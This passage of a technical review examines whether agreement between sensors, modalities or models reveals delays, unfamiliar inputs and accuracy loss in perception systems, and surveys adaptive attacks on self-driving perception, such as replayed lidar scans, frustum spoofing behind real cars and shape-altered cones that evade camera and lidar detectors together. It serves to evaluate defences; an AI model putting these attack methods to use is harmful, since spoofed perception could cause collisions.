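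The size of the effect also depends on the network and the task. For BEVFusion, another detection network, delaying the lidar by one frame on nuScenes reduced precision for cars from 88.8 to 30.5, while delaying the camera by one frame reduced it only to 82.2. A car-tracking network relied more on the camera. Its accuracy fell from 82.1 to 22.1 when the camera was three frames late, but only to 81.3 when the lidar was three frames late.

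Fusion can conceal conflicts between sensors. In one example, an old lidar scan contained a pedestrian who was no longer in the camera image, and the fused network still reported the pedestrian. Separate camera and lidar detectors would have given conflicting results.

If both sensors are late by the same amount, their data still agrees, so comparing them doesn't reveal the delay. In the experiments, delaying both sensors by five frames reduced the tracker's accuracy by only 1.4%, but delaying both by one frame reduced BEVFusion's precision for cars to 9.6.

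In a simulation with the driving software Autoware, replayed lidar scans caused a head-on collision with a truck that the car had not detected. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues argue that existing checks would miss the attack. Objects in a replayed scan still move plausibly, so PercepGuard would accept them, and a small delay could stay within the tolerance of a check that compares sensors. They did not test these defences, and they did not try the attack on a real car. They suggest countermeasures such as cryptographically signed timestamps and comparisons with the car's own motion sensors.

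### Delay, misalignment or a wrong detection?

When camera and lidar boxes don't line up, comparing the mismatch across several objects helps to tell a timing or calibration problem from a wrong detection.

| Cause | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Rotated sensor | All objects shift by roughly the same number of pixels |
| Sensor shifted sideways | Near objects shift by more pixels than distant ones |
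| Late data | The mismatch grows with the object's speed relative to the car |
| Wrong detection | One object doesn't match, while those around it do |

If a bump turns the lidar by 2 degrees and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, every lidar box near the centre of the image shifts about 35 pixels sideways. A car 10 metres away is 180 pixels wide, so its camera and lidar boxes still have an IoU of 0.67. At 40 metres the car is only 45 pixels wide, and the IoU falls to 0.13. A check based only on IoU would accept the near car and report a conflict over the distant one, wrongly suggesting a fault in that detection. Measuring the shift in pixels would show that the lidar boxes for both cars had moved by the same amount.

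Speed provides a similar test for delay. If the lidar is 0.1 seconds late and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a parked van will appear 2 metres too far away. An oncoming car at the same speed will appear 4 metres too far away, while a car ahead that keeps pace will appear in the right place. Radar can measure how quickly the distance to each object is changing, so the system can divide each position error by that rate. The result is 0.1 seconds for both the van and the oncoming car, which suggests a delay. If the van were in the right place and only the oncoming car appeared 4 metres too far away, no single delay could explain both results.

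The patterns can also look alike. When a car turns at 20 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds produces the same 2-degree shift as a rotated sensor. Driving straight distinguishes the two causes, because the shift from the delay disappears. On a road with only one other vehicle, there may be too few objects to reveal a pattern, although fixed structures such as kerbs and poles can help.

After estimating a delay or rotation that fits most objects, the system can correct for it and check the remaining mismatch. The correction needs a limit, because a system that realigned its sensors after every disagreement could treat a scene-wide perception error as a calibration problem and remove the mismatch that would have exposed it.

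## Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar inputs?

This question can apply to a single input or to a whole dataset. A car that meets an overturned lorry must detect within a fraction of a second whether that frame is unlike anything in the model's training data. A developer with a week of unlabelled images recorded in fog needs to know how accurate the model was on the whole collection, and has time to compare thousands of predictions.

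If the overturned lorry belongs to none of the model's classes, every label the model can give it is wrong. Cars in fog still belong to one of those classes, and the model may label most of them correctly.

### Do modalities disagree more on unfamiliar clips?

*MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies the first problem using networks that recognise actions in video. Its benchmark combines five datasets, which together contain more than 85,000 clips. Each network receives a clip as ordinary video and as optical flow (the movement of each pixel from one frame to the next), and in some tests also receives the audio. Each modality has its own classifier, and another classifier combines the features from all of them.

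The researchers measured disagreement by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the video and flow classifiers gave each class. This distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 2 when no class gets a nonzero probability from both classifiers. For example, if the video classifier gives "run", "jump" and "climb" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the flow classifier gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the differences are 0.7, 0.7 and 0, so the distance is 1.4.

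On HMDB51, the average distance was 0.63 for clips of familiar actions and 1.42 for actions missing from the training data. Dong and colleagues found similar gaps on three other datasets. They explain that training teaches both classifiers the right answer for familiar actions, but when the action is new, each must guess from its own kind of data. These distances compare only video with flow, which software computes from the same video. A dirty lens would therefore affect both, so this is weaker evidence about separate sensors than the word "modality" suggests.

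### Training the modalities to disagree

Dong and colleagues then designed a training method, Agree-to-Disagree, to widen this gap. For each training clip, it removes the correct class from the video and flow predictions and measures the distance between the probabilities that remain. The training loss is the usual classification loss minus a multiple of this distance:

L = L_class − γ × D(video, flow)

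where D is the distance without the correct class and γ sets how much it counts. The network therefore does best when both classifiers favour the correct action but spread their remaining probability over different wrong ones. If the action is "run", the video classifier might give the remainder to "walk" and the flow classifier might give it to "jump". The hope is that these different preferences will take over when no familiar action fits.

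The researchers also created artificial outliers by mixing the features of clips from similar classes. They trained the classifiers to be uncertain about these mixtures and to disagree on them across all classes.

The benchmark's false positive rate is the percentage of unfamiliar clips that the detector misses by classifying them as familiar. The evaluation sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar clips as unfamiliar. The table shows the false positive rate for tests in which the network learned some of a dataset's classes and was then tested on the others. The detector in these tests was the energy score, a standard measure of how strongly the combined classifier responds to the classes it knows.

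| Dataset | Ordinary training | Agree-to-Disagree | With artificial outliers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| HMDB51 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.4 |
| Kinetics-600 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 63.7 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.7 | 67.0 | 67.9 |

The method helped on every dataset, but the detector still missed about two-thirds of the unfamiliar clips on the two hardest. Adding audio did not reliably reduce misses. With ordinary training on EPIC-Kitchens, it lowered the energy score's miss rate from 76.7% to 69.2% but raised that of a detector based on the nearest training examples from 75.9% to 80.2%.

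The energy score uses only the combined classifier's output, so the detector doesn't measure the disagreement that the network was trained to produce. The gains could come from other changes that the training made to the features, so these results don't show that disagreement is a good way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Raw disagreement as an alarm

*Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the distance between single-modality predictions as a detector of unfamiliar clips, once with all classes and once without the predicted class. Both versions were weak indicators, even though Agree-to-Disagree had trained the network to produce such differences.

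This is consistent with the averages of 0.63 and 1.42, because two groups can have very different averages and still overlap. The familiar clips with the largest disagreement set the threshold for a detector limited to 5% false alarms. If flow is a poor guide to some familiar action, the two classifiers will often disagree about it.

Doorenbos and colleagues therefore looked at how the combined classifier resolves such differences. On familiar clips, a weighted sum of the single-modality outputs predicts its output almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998 on HMDB51. For each class, they fit the weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant w₀ on familiar clips:

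predicted combined score = w₁ × video score + w₂ × flow score + w₀

These scores are the raw values a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. For a new clip, the method predicts the combined scores, converts both the predicted and the actual scores to probabilities, and measures the distance between them. A large distance means the network has combined its modalities in an unusual way.

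Suppose the weights for "pour" are 0.6 and 0.5 and the constant is 0. If video gives "pour" a score of 5 and flow gives it 2, the predicted combined score is 4. An actual score close to 4 is normal for this network, even though the two modalities differ considerably, but a score of 1 would be suspicious. With two modalities, the method fits only three numbers per class, and it worked almost as well with 1% of the familiar clips set aside for fitting them.

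In a direct comparison, this score missed fewer unfamiliar clips than raw disagreement did, by 9.9 percentage points when the clips came from held-out classes of Kinetics-600 and by 16.0 points when they came from HMDB51.

The main result comes from a hybrid detector, which adds two other signals: whether the combined features fall outside their usual range, and how confidently the combined classifier chooses a known class. On the Kinetics-600 "far-OOD" tests, where the unfamiliar clips come from four other datasets, the hybrid's average false positive rate (the share of unfamiliar clips it missed) was 39.7%, compared with 45.9% for the previous best detector. Both detectors used the same trained network, so the improvement comes from the detection method.

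Doorenbos and colleagues also removed signals one at a time, and the results suggest that comparing modalities may have contributed little. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar clips missed by a network trained on Kinetics-600.

| Signals in the detector | Held-out Kinetics classes | Clips from the HAC dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Modality comparison only | 64.1 | 57.1 |
| Class scores only | 64.8 | 46.8 |
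| Features and class scores | 64.8 | 41.7 |
| All three | 64.0 | 41.6 |

Adding the modality comparison to the other two signals reduced misses by 0.8 percentage points in one test and 0.1 in the other. It may help more on clips from UCF101, where the hybrid made its largest gain, reducing misses from 52.6% to 37.6%, but these tests did not include that dataset. On the available evidence, the modality comparison is useful alongside the other signals but should not replace them.

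Adding a modality can still help by improving those other signals. When the network learned from kitchen videos and the unfamiliar clips came from Kinetics-600, the hybrid missed 12.8% of those clips with video and flow, 10.8% with video, flow and audio, and 48.5% with audio alone.

### Disagreement on ordinary inputs

Disagreement also accompanies mistakes on familiar classes. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence of a combined prediction with that of each single-modality prediction. On four action datasets, the combined prediction was less confident than at least one single-modality prediction much more often when the network misclassified a familiar action than when it was right. They suggest that conflicting evidence from the modalities lowers the combined confidence.

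An alarm based on such a conflict may therefore mean that the action is new, or that the network has misclassified a familiar one. In a car, a warning may be useful in both cases, but a detector that is good at one can be worse at the other. When Liu and colleagues used the energy score to separate wrong from right predictions on familiar Kinetics-600 classes, its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the network's plain confidence.

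The problem is more severe in omni models, which process audio, images and text through one shared language model. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three of these models the same questions and the same four answer choices, with the evidence as either a sound or an image. The questions came from two tasks in an existing benchmark, 1,350 from the "external" task and 465 from the "spatial" one. The table shows how often a model's answer changed with the modality.

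| Model | External task | Spatial task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23% | 65% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61% | 54% |

If the two versions of each question are equivalent, the 70% disagreement rate in the table means that MiniCPM-o answered at least 35% of the spatial questions incorrectly in one of the two modalities. Disagreement was a valid sign of error here but would have been a poor sign of an unfamiliar input.

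Cho and Park didn't test unfamiliar inputs. But if 10 inputs in 1,000 were unfamiliar and all 10 caused disagreement, about 228 of the 990 ordinary inputs would also cause disagreement, even at the lowest rate in the table. If every disagreement raised an alarm, only about 4% of alarms would concern an unfamiliar input. A graded score could do better than this yes-or-no comparison if unfamiliar inputs caused unusually large differences, which is the reason to measure disagreement against its normal level, as consistency energy does for different tasks.

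The study also shows that disagreement can start inside the model. The researchers took questions on which the modalities agreed and shifted the internal representation of the answer for only one modality. With a large shift, the answers differed on 77% to 100% of these questions, depending on the model and task. Applying the same shift to both modalities produced disagreement on only 5% to 25%. The inputs had not changed, so disagreement between an omni model's answers need not come from anything unusual in the scene.

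### Estimating accuracy on a new collection

Occasional disagreement on ordinary inputs matters less for the developer with a week of foggy images, because they can measure how much the rate of disagreement has changed. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this change to estimate accuracy. The method compares several models that perform the same task on the same kind of input, so it needs no second sensor.

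They started from a pattern that Miller and colleagues had found. If we plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a new dataset, the points often lie close to a straight line. Someone who knew the line could use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new dataset from its accuracy on familiar data, but finding the line takes labelled examples from the new dataset.

Baek and colleagues discovered that agreement often follows nearly the same line. Agreement requires no labels, so the researchers calculated it for many pairs of models on both datasets and fitted a line through the results. They then used this line for accuracy:

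Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Here a and b are the slope and intercept of the agreement line. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, which brings the points closer to a straight line. For example, it turns 50% into 0 and 95% into 1.645.

One test added artificial fog to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 95% accuracy on clear images, this gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, or an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted with labels gives 87.4%, less than one percentage point lower.

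Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 datasets. A refined version of the method also uses each pair's agreement on the new data and needs at least three models. On eight datasets where the points formed a clear line, its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same datasets.

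This method relies on a pattern that researchers have observed but not fully explained. Unlike the calculation from three independent views, it doesn't require the models' errors to be independent. A developer can partly test the pattern without labels by checking whether the agreement points form a line. They didn't on Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals) or iWildCam (wildlife photographs from different camera locations), where the average errors were about 5 points.

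An estimate can still be inaccurate when the agreement points fit a clear line. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of images in the same ten classes, the fit was almost perfect, but the line's slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for accuracy. This dataset had the largest error of the eight, at 3.9 points.

### Models that are too similar

The method works only if the models make different enough mistakes on the new data. Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained separately from scratch. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and adjust it briefly for their own task. Several versions of one foundation model may share most of its weaknesses.

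*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making such versions differ: giving the final layer different random starting values, changing the order of the training examples, and training each version on a different 10% of the data. Only the random starting values reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line.

When versions of CLIP, an image model, were tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error in their estimated accuracy averaged 14.6% of the true accuracy if the versions differed in their starting values, 37.0% if they differed in the order of their data, and 35.9% if they differed in the subset of data used. At a true accuracy of 50%, the smallest of these errors would be about 7 percentage points.

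With different orderings or subsets, the versions agreed nearly as often on the new data as on familiar data, although their accuracy had fallen. These failures were dangerous because a developer who trusted the agreement line would have concluded that the new conditions had done little harm.

Combining different foundation models can also supply the necessary variety. After the researchers adjusted language models from the Llama, GPT and OPT families for question answering and text classification, the models followed one line on those tasks. Image models with different original training data may follow different lines. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used without adjustment, and the researchers advise against using it as the only signal of performance under new conditions.

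### Where the estimate fails

In a broader test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets, and checked whether each method ranked the models in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that models predicted to be more accurate tended to be less accurate.

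The agreement method had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, but a method that counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold did so on 19. Comparing models is therefore not clearly better than using each model's own confidence, at least for ranking them.

On Camelyon17 the correlation was −0.64, and on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it was −0.53. A hospital that used agreement to choose a model on either dataset would have tended to pick a bad one. The method also did poorly on CelebA, a set of face photographs, with a correlation of 0.16. Yu and colleagues explain that most blond people in the training photographs were women, so models learned to use sex to predict hair colour and confidently misclassified blond men. Models that learn the same false clue tend to make the same mistakes, so they can still agree when their accuracy falls.

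Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as added noise or blur, which earlier studies had used most often. Results were less consistent on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different way of collecting data. All 29 datasets are for classifying images or text, so they provide no direct evidence about object detection or depth estimation on a car.

### An average does not identify the errors

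Like the estimate from three views, an estimate based on agreement applies only to the collection as a whole. If a model has an estimated accuracy of 88% on 10,000 foggy images, about 1,200 of its answers are wrong, but the estimate doesn't show which ones.

The collection also has to be large enough to estimate the agreement rate precisely. If two models agree on 80% of 100 images, the standard error is 4 percentage points. With 10,000 images it falls to 0.4 points. A car recording ten frames a second would need nearly 17 minutes to collect that many, and successive frames are so similar that they carry much less information than 10,000 separate photographs.

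A short failure can have little effect on accuracy averaged over a much longer period. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 9,900 images but only 20% of another 100, recorded during ten seconds of glare. Its overall accuracy is 94.25%, only 0.75 points below normal.

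## Can an attacker make the outputs agree?

An attacker can learn what the system compares and look for an error that passes the check. Fog, by contrast, affects a camera in the same way whether or not the system compares its images with lidar.

In many of the tests described so far, the attackers tried only to cause a wrong output. A high detection rate in such a test means that existing attacks have side effects the check can measure, not that an attacker couldn't avoid them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which examines ten methods of detecting manipulated images, argues that any defence should easily catch an attacker who is unaware of it. A much harder test gives the attacker full access to the detector. Chen and colleagues write that their check between tasks works "as long as" an attack makes the outputs inconsistent, and an adaptive attacker tries to keep them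 consistent.

### When do the attacker's two goals conflict?

An adaptive attacker needs both a wrong output and a passed check. The usual approach is to combine these goals into one quantity and search for a change δ to the input x, within some size limit, that makes the quantity as small as possible:

−L(x + δ) + λ × g(x + δ)

L is the loss of the network under attack, g is the check's suspicion score, and λ sets the weight given to passing the check. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers and tests it with an objective of this form.

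An attacker's goals of fooling a classifier and evading a detector conflict if the changes that increase the classifier's loss also increase the detector's suspicion score. *When Not to Classify* (2017) gives this as a reason for optimism, since defeating both may be difficult or require visible changes. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker with full access to both is hard to stop.

Sometimes the conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the detector comes from a poor search method. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that attacks often used too much of the permitted change on one goal. For example, an image could have a very low suspicion score while the classifier still labelled it correctly. Their improved search stopped progress on one goal from undoing progress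 on the other, and it defeated four published detectors. In each case the classifier's accuracy fell to zero and the detector's AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. One detector's developers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded, but the new attack succeeded almost every time with the detector set to a 5% false alarm rate.

Those detectors all looked for signs of manipulation in a single image, so the result doesn't apply directly to a comparison between a camera and a lidar. It does show that a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of security, because a better search might have succeeded.

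In other cases, the attacker's goals of causing an error and avoiding an alarm do conflict. Suppose a camera and a lidar both measure the distance to a car 30 metres away, and the check raises an alarm if the readings differ by more than 3 metres. An attacker who controls only the lidar can move its reading to 33 metres without an alarm, but not to 45, so the check limits the size of the error. The goals don't conflict if the attacker controls both sensors and can move both readings to 45 metres, or if the attacker changes something that only one sensor measures, such as the colour of a traffic light.

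### Objects that don't fit the scene

Some checks compare each detected object with the rest of the scene. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a stop sign altered by an attacker so that a detector labels it a speed limit sign. Stop signs usually stand near pedestrian crossings, where speed limit signs are rare, so the label does not fit the surroundings.

Their check works with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. For each region, the check builds a context profile that records the region's appearance and its relation to other regions of the same object, other objects, the background and the whole scene. Each class has its own autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct normal profiles of that class. If the detector labels the stop sign a speed limit sign, the check passes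 the sign's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which reconstructs the unfamiliar profile badly. The large error triggers an alarm.

Li and colleagues tested attacks that changed an object's class, hid an object or created a false one. The check's AUC was above 0.95 in most cases. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector, but they altered only one object or region and didn't try to pass the check. The rest of the scene therefore remained correct and could contradict the false label.

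*ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), by a group that included several of the same researchers, removed both limits. Its attack made small changes across the whole image to try to give every region a context profile that was normal for its label. The table shows the results on two photograph datasets, with the check set to a false alarm rate of 10%. "Passed" is the percentage of successful deceptions that the check didn't flag.

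| Dataset and goal | Unaware of the check: fooled detector | Unaware: passed | Adaptive: fooled detector | Adaptive: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, wrong class | 97 | 20 | 89 | 91 |
| PASCAL VOC, hidden object | 99 | 30 | 99 | 87 |
| PASCAL VOC, false object | 91 | 44 | 68 | 96 |
| MS COCO, wrong class | 93 | 12 | 87 | 84 |
| MS COCO, hidden object | 97 | 11 | 91 | 76 |
| MS COCO, false object | 78 | 19 | 66 | 86 |

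The adaptive attack fooled the detector in over 85% of cases in four of the six tests. In five of the six, over 80% of the attacks that fooled the detector also passed the check. The attacker's overall success rate, which is the product of these two rates, rose from 19% to 80% for wrong classes on PASCAL VOC.

The attack often succeeded by falsifying more of the scene than the target object. In one image, it made the detector label a car as a TV monitor and report a table in the car park, which made the monitor less out of place. In another, it made the detector label a car as a bicycle and report a person on top of it. The attack tended to succeed less often as the number of objects in the image rose, and Yin and colleagues suspect that more objects are harder to falsify consistently.

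This attack did much better than the one Chen and colleagues used against their own check. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues optimised against the profiles and autoencoders that the check used, while Chen and colleagues optimised against a substitute for theirs. The checks also differ in other ways, so we can't conclude that comparing tasks is safer than comparing objects with their context.

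### One object that deceives camera and lidar

A second sensor should make this kind of attack harder. A sticker can change an object's colour but barely affects lidar, while a laser aimed at the lidar may have no useful effect on the camera. But the attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) changes an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar points.

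Researchers designed traffic cones, benches and toy cars to evade two lidar detectors and two camera detectors from the driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware, whose parameters they knew. They rendered each object into 100 real driving scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, and counted a success only when both the lidar detector and the camera detector missed it. The cones and benches succeeded in all 100 scenes and the toy cars in 91 to 97, depending on the pair of detectors. Random changes of a similar size to a cone's shape succeeded in only 8% of scenes, which shows that the attack depended on the specific design and not just on deforming the cone.

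The physical tests were smaller. Using a lidar on a real car, the detector found a printed 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 scans and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers tested both sensors together on a model road, with a cone printed at about one-seventh of its real size. Both detectors missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, and at 17 of 20 when the team substituted a lidar detector that the cone was not designed to fool. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The team did not test a full-sized cone with both sensors on a real car.

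These results are direct evidence against comparing detections. Apollo and Autoware run separate camera and lidar detectors, and their outputs agreed because both missed the cone. The cone still reflected laser pulses, so a check on the raw lidar points might have detected something solid in the road. Cao and colleagues did not test such a check.

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, placed a digital object on the roofs of cars in the KITTI dataset to hide the cars. They tested two models that combine camera and lidar data differently. Frustum-PointNet uses the camera to find a region, then looks for a car among the lidar points there, while EPNet merges features from both sensors inside one network. The researchers also measured the effect of deceiving only one sensor and of using a plain grey ball. The table gives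 the percentage of previously detected cars that each model then missed.

| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ball | 24.4 | 5.5 |
| Designed to deceive lidar only | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| Designed to deceive camera only | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Designed to deceive both | 55.6 | 63.2 |

Deceiving both sensors worked best, but most of the effect on EPNet came from the camera attack alone. Adding the lidar attack raised the miss rate by less than 15 percentage points. The plain ball accounted for almost half the misses by Frustum-PointNet. A detection counted as a miss if its IoU with the real car was 0.7 or less, so some "hidden" cars still had a box that was the wrong size or slightly out of place.

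Each model produces one combined answer, so there are no separate camera and lidar outputs to compare. The experiment shows that fusion did not provide enough protection, but it doesn't test a consistency check.

### The frustum attack

An attacker may not need to deceive the camera. The box around an object in a camera image doesn't fix the object's distance, so the object could be anywhere inside a pyramid that widens away from the camera. A section of this pyramid is called a frustum. If an attacker creates false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, the points line up with that car's box in the image. The system may then treat the box as confirmation of the false object.

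R. Spencer Hallyburton and colleagues introduced this attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They first tried ordinary lidar spoofing, which ignores the camera. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fusion models. A fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

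They then simulated over 75 million frustum attacks on seven detectors, three of which used lidar alone. Nearly 100% of real cars 15 to 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one of the settings the researchers tried produced a false object. This figure applies to an attacker who can find the right setting for each car. The average success rate could be much lower. If only one of 100 settings worked on each car, every car would be attackable even though 99% of the attempts failed.

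Existing defences performed badly. CARLO, which checks for laser pulses that seem to pass through a detected object, missed more than 99% of the successful attacks on the fusion models. Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty region behind an object, missed 58% to 91% of those attacks and also rejected at least 64% of the real objects.

The researchers argued that Liu and Park's LIFE is unlikely to detect the false points, but they didn't run it. Two of its tests compare the sensors in the image plane, where the false points line up with a real car. The remaining test checks only a few distinctive points, which are unlikely to coincide with the false ones. The argument is plausible, particularly since Liu and Park acknowledged that LIFE can't detect false objects close behind real ones, but without an experiment there is no detection rate.

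Comparing distances would close part of this gap. With the two side-by-side cameras described earlier, a one-pixel error can make a car 20 metres away appear to be between 19.4 and 20.6 metres away, so a false object several metres behind it should cause an alarm. At 50 metres, the range is 47 to 54 metres, so a check that tolerates this error would also accept a false object 3 metres behind the car.

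Comparing successive frames didn't stop the attack either. In a two-second simulation, Hallyburton and colleagues moved the false points gradually, as if a car were accelerating towards the victim. The tracker rejected detections too far from its predictions, but accepted eight of the ten false positions and predicted a collision about one second later. In another simulation, Apollo braked for a false object.

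The team also used physical equipment to create false points behind a real car, and could move the points nearer or farther away. The victim's sensor and the spoofing device both stayed still, so the team did not demonstrate the attack on a moving victim, which would require the device to stay aimed at the sensor.

### What does *Cross-Modal Phantom* show?

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes deceiving a camera and a lidar with separate devices, so that a false object appears at the same place in the image and the scan. Khan and Hasan simulated the result by inserting a picture of a car or pedestrian into a KITTI image and matching points into the lidar scan. The detector found the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). It found 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians.

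Khan and Hasan conclude that agreement between the sensors can by itself compromise perception, but their experiment doesn't show that agreement made a difference. They didn't test the false lidar points alone, the false picture alone, or both in different places. If the lidar points alone had produced 340 detections, the matching picture would have added almost nothing, whereas a count of 20 would have made the study strong evidence that agreement matters.

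The missing control matters especially because the detector was built on PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as a lidar-only model. Khan and Hasan describe a version that attaches image features to the lidar points, but they did not measure how much those features affected the result. They also took the false objects from real cars and pedestrians in KITTI's training scenes. A lidar detector should find most such objects regardless of the camera image, and this detector may have learned from some of the same examples.

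The study did not include an explicit consistency check either, so the 85.5% measures how often the inserted objects were detected, not how often they evaded a defence. A well-matched pair would probably pass a check that compares only boxes and positions. If an attacker could give both sensors exactly the data a real pedestrian would produce, no comparison between those two sensors could reveal the attack. But this conclusion follows from the assumption, and the experiment adds little evidence for it.

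It is still unclear whether anyone could produce such data on a road. The simulation assumed that both physical attacks had already worked, and Khan and Hasan left the hardware to future work. A real attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car, know how its camera and lidar are aligned, and keep the false signals together as the car approached.

### How much does a check cost the attacker?

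Defenders can reasonably argue that a check is useful even if an attacker can beat it, as long as doing so requires more access, better timing, a more difficult position or control of more sensors. But researchers have measured only some of these requirements.

Attackers seem to be only slightly hindered by a lack of access to the defender's software. Yin and colleagues repeated their attack on PASCAL VOC without the check's parameters or training data, using a substitute system they trained themselves. The share of attacks that fooled the detector fell from 99% to 85% when the goal was to hide an object but hardly changed for the other goals, and the share that then passed the check stayed about the same. Cao and colleagues' objects worked about 75% of the time against detectors they weren't designed for. The frustum attack requires no knowledge of the software, only the approximate position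 of a real object.

Limiting what the attacker could alter had a larger effect. When Yin and colleagues could change only the target region, the share of false objects that fooled the detector fell from 68% to 35%, although 95% of the successful ones still passed the check. PercepGuard missed most adaptive attacks only when the patch covered over half the image. The angle between the cameras matters for multi-camera patches, and the cameras on one car see a distant patch from nearly the same direction.

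*MirrorGuard* (2026) defends lidar against mirrors that make a reflected object appear in the wrong place, and it measures what an attacker would physically need to defeat one of its tests. The test relies on brightness, because the reflections in real recordings were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright to the lidar as the background at the same distance. The researchers let an attacker who knew the defence brighten the false points. At about twice the recorded brightness, the test still detected the false object in all 18 simulated drives, as early as before. An attacker would therefore need a reflection more than about twice as bright as those recorded, but the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to find a suitable object. A white car looked promising, but its reflection was only 0.135 times as bright as the background. The test compares lidar points with their background and not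 with another sensor, but developers of other checks could report what an attacker would need in the same way.

It is less clear how much additional sensors hinder an attacker. Cao and colleagues note that separate attacks on the camera and lidar would cost more and need precise timing, but their altered cone avoided both problems. They suggest adding radar or more widely spaced sensors, but tested neither. Even three kinds of sensor may not be enough. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 attack that used one object against camera, lidar and radar together.

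None of these attack studies measured how hard it is to get the timing right. Khan and Hasan note that the false camera and lidar signals must arrive within the same fusion cycle, and the KITTI lidar takes about 100 milliseconds per scan. They did not test how often real devices could achieve this. The studies also don't estimate how much an attack would cost or how likely the attacker is to be caught.

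The effort an attack takes matters because an attacker can try more than once. If a check catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who leaves an altered object in the road does no further work as each car passes. The object's successes are not independent, because if it deceives one car, it may also deceive the next car with the same sensors and software.

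## When do the outputs fail together without an attacker?

Outputs fail together when something they all depend on goes wrong. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. If the resulting errors match, a consistency check won't detect them.

### What outputs can share

Two networks trained on the same images lack the same examples, even if their designs have nothing in common. Labels can also cause shared errors. Suppose annotators draw 3D boxes around groups of lidar points, and developers use those boxes to train both a lidar detector and a camera detector. A distant pedestrian who reflects no laser pulses gets no box, so the camera detector learns to treat such pedestrians as background. Testing on the same labels won't reveal the problem, because both detectors match the labels when they report nothing.

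A shared backbone passes its errors to every task that uses it. If its features barely distinguish a dark tyre from the dark road, the detector, the depth map and the segmentation may all miss the tyre.

Different sensors don't help if no model has learned the type of object in front of them. In a simulation described in the next section, camera and lidar detectors both missed a deer. As with the altered traffic cone, a check on the raw lidar points might still find an obstacle.

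Outputs can also fail together because they depend on the same equipment or reference data. Two sensors that use one faulty clock can both be late by the same amount, in which case they still agree. An outdated map can cause errors in every module that uses it to locate lanes. Sensors can also lose calibration together and remain consistent with one another. If two cameras sit on one bracket and the bracket turns by 1 degree, their views still match, but both place a car 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres too far to one side.

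### Twenty-seven programs and one million inputs

Engineers relied on separate development long before neural networks were used in cars. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Two early experiments counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they couldn't have detected a mistake that both versions made.

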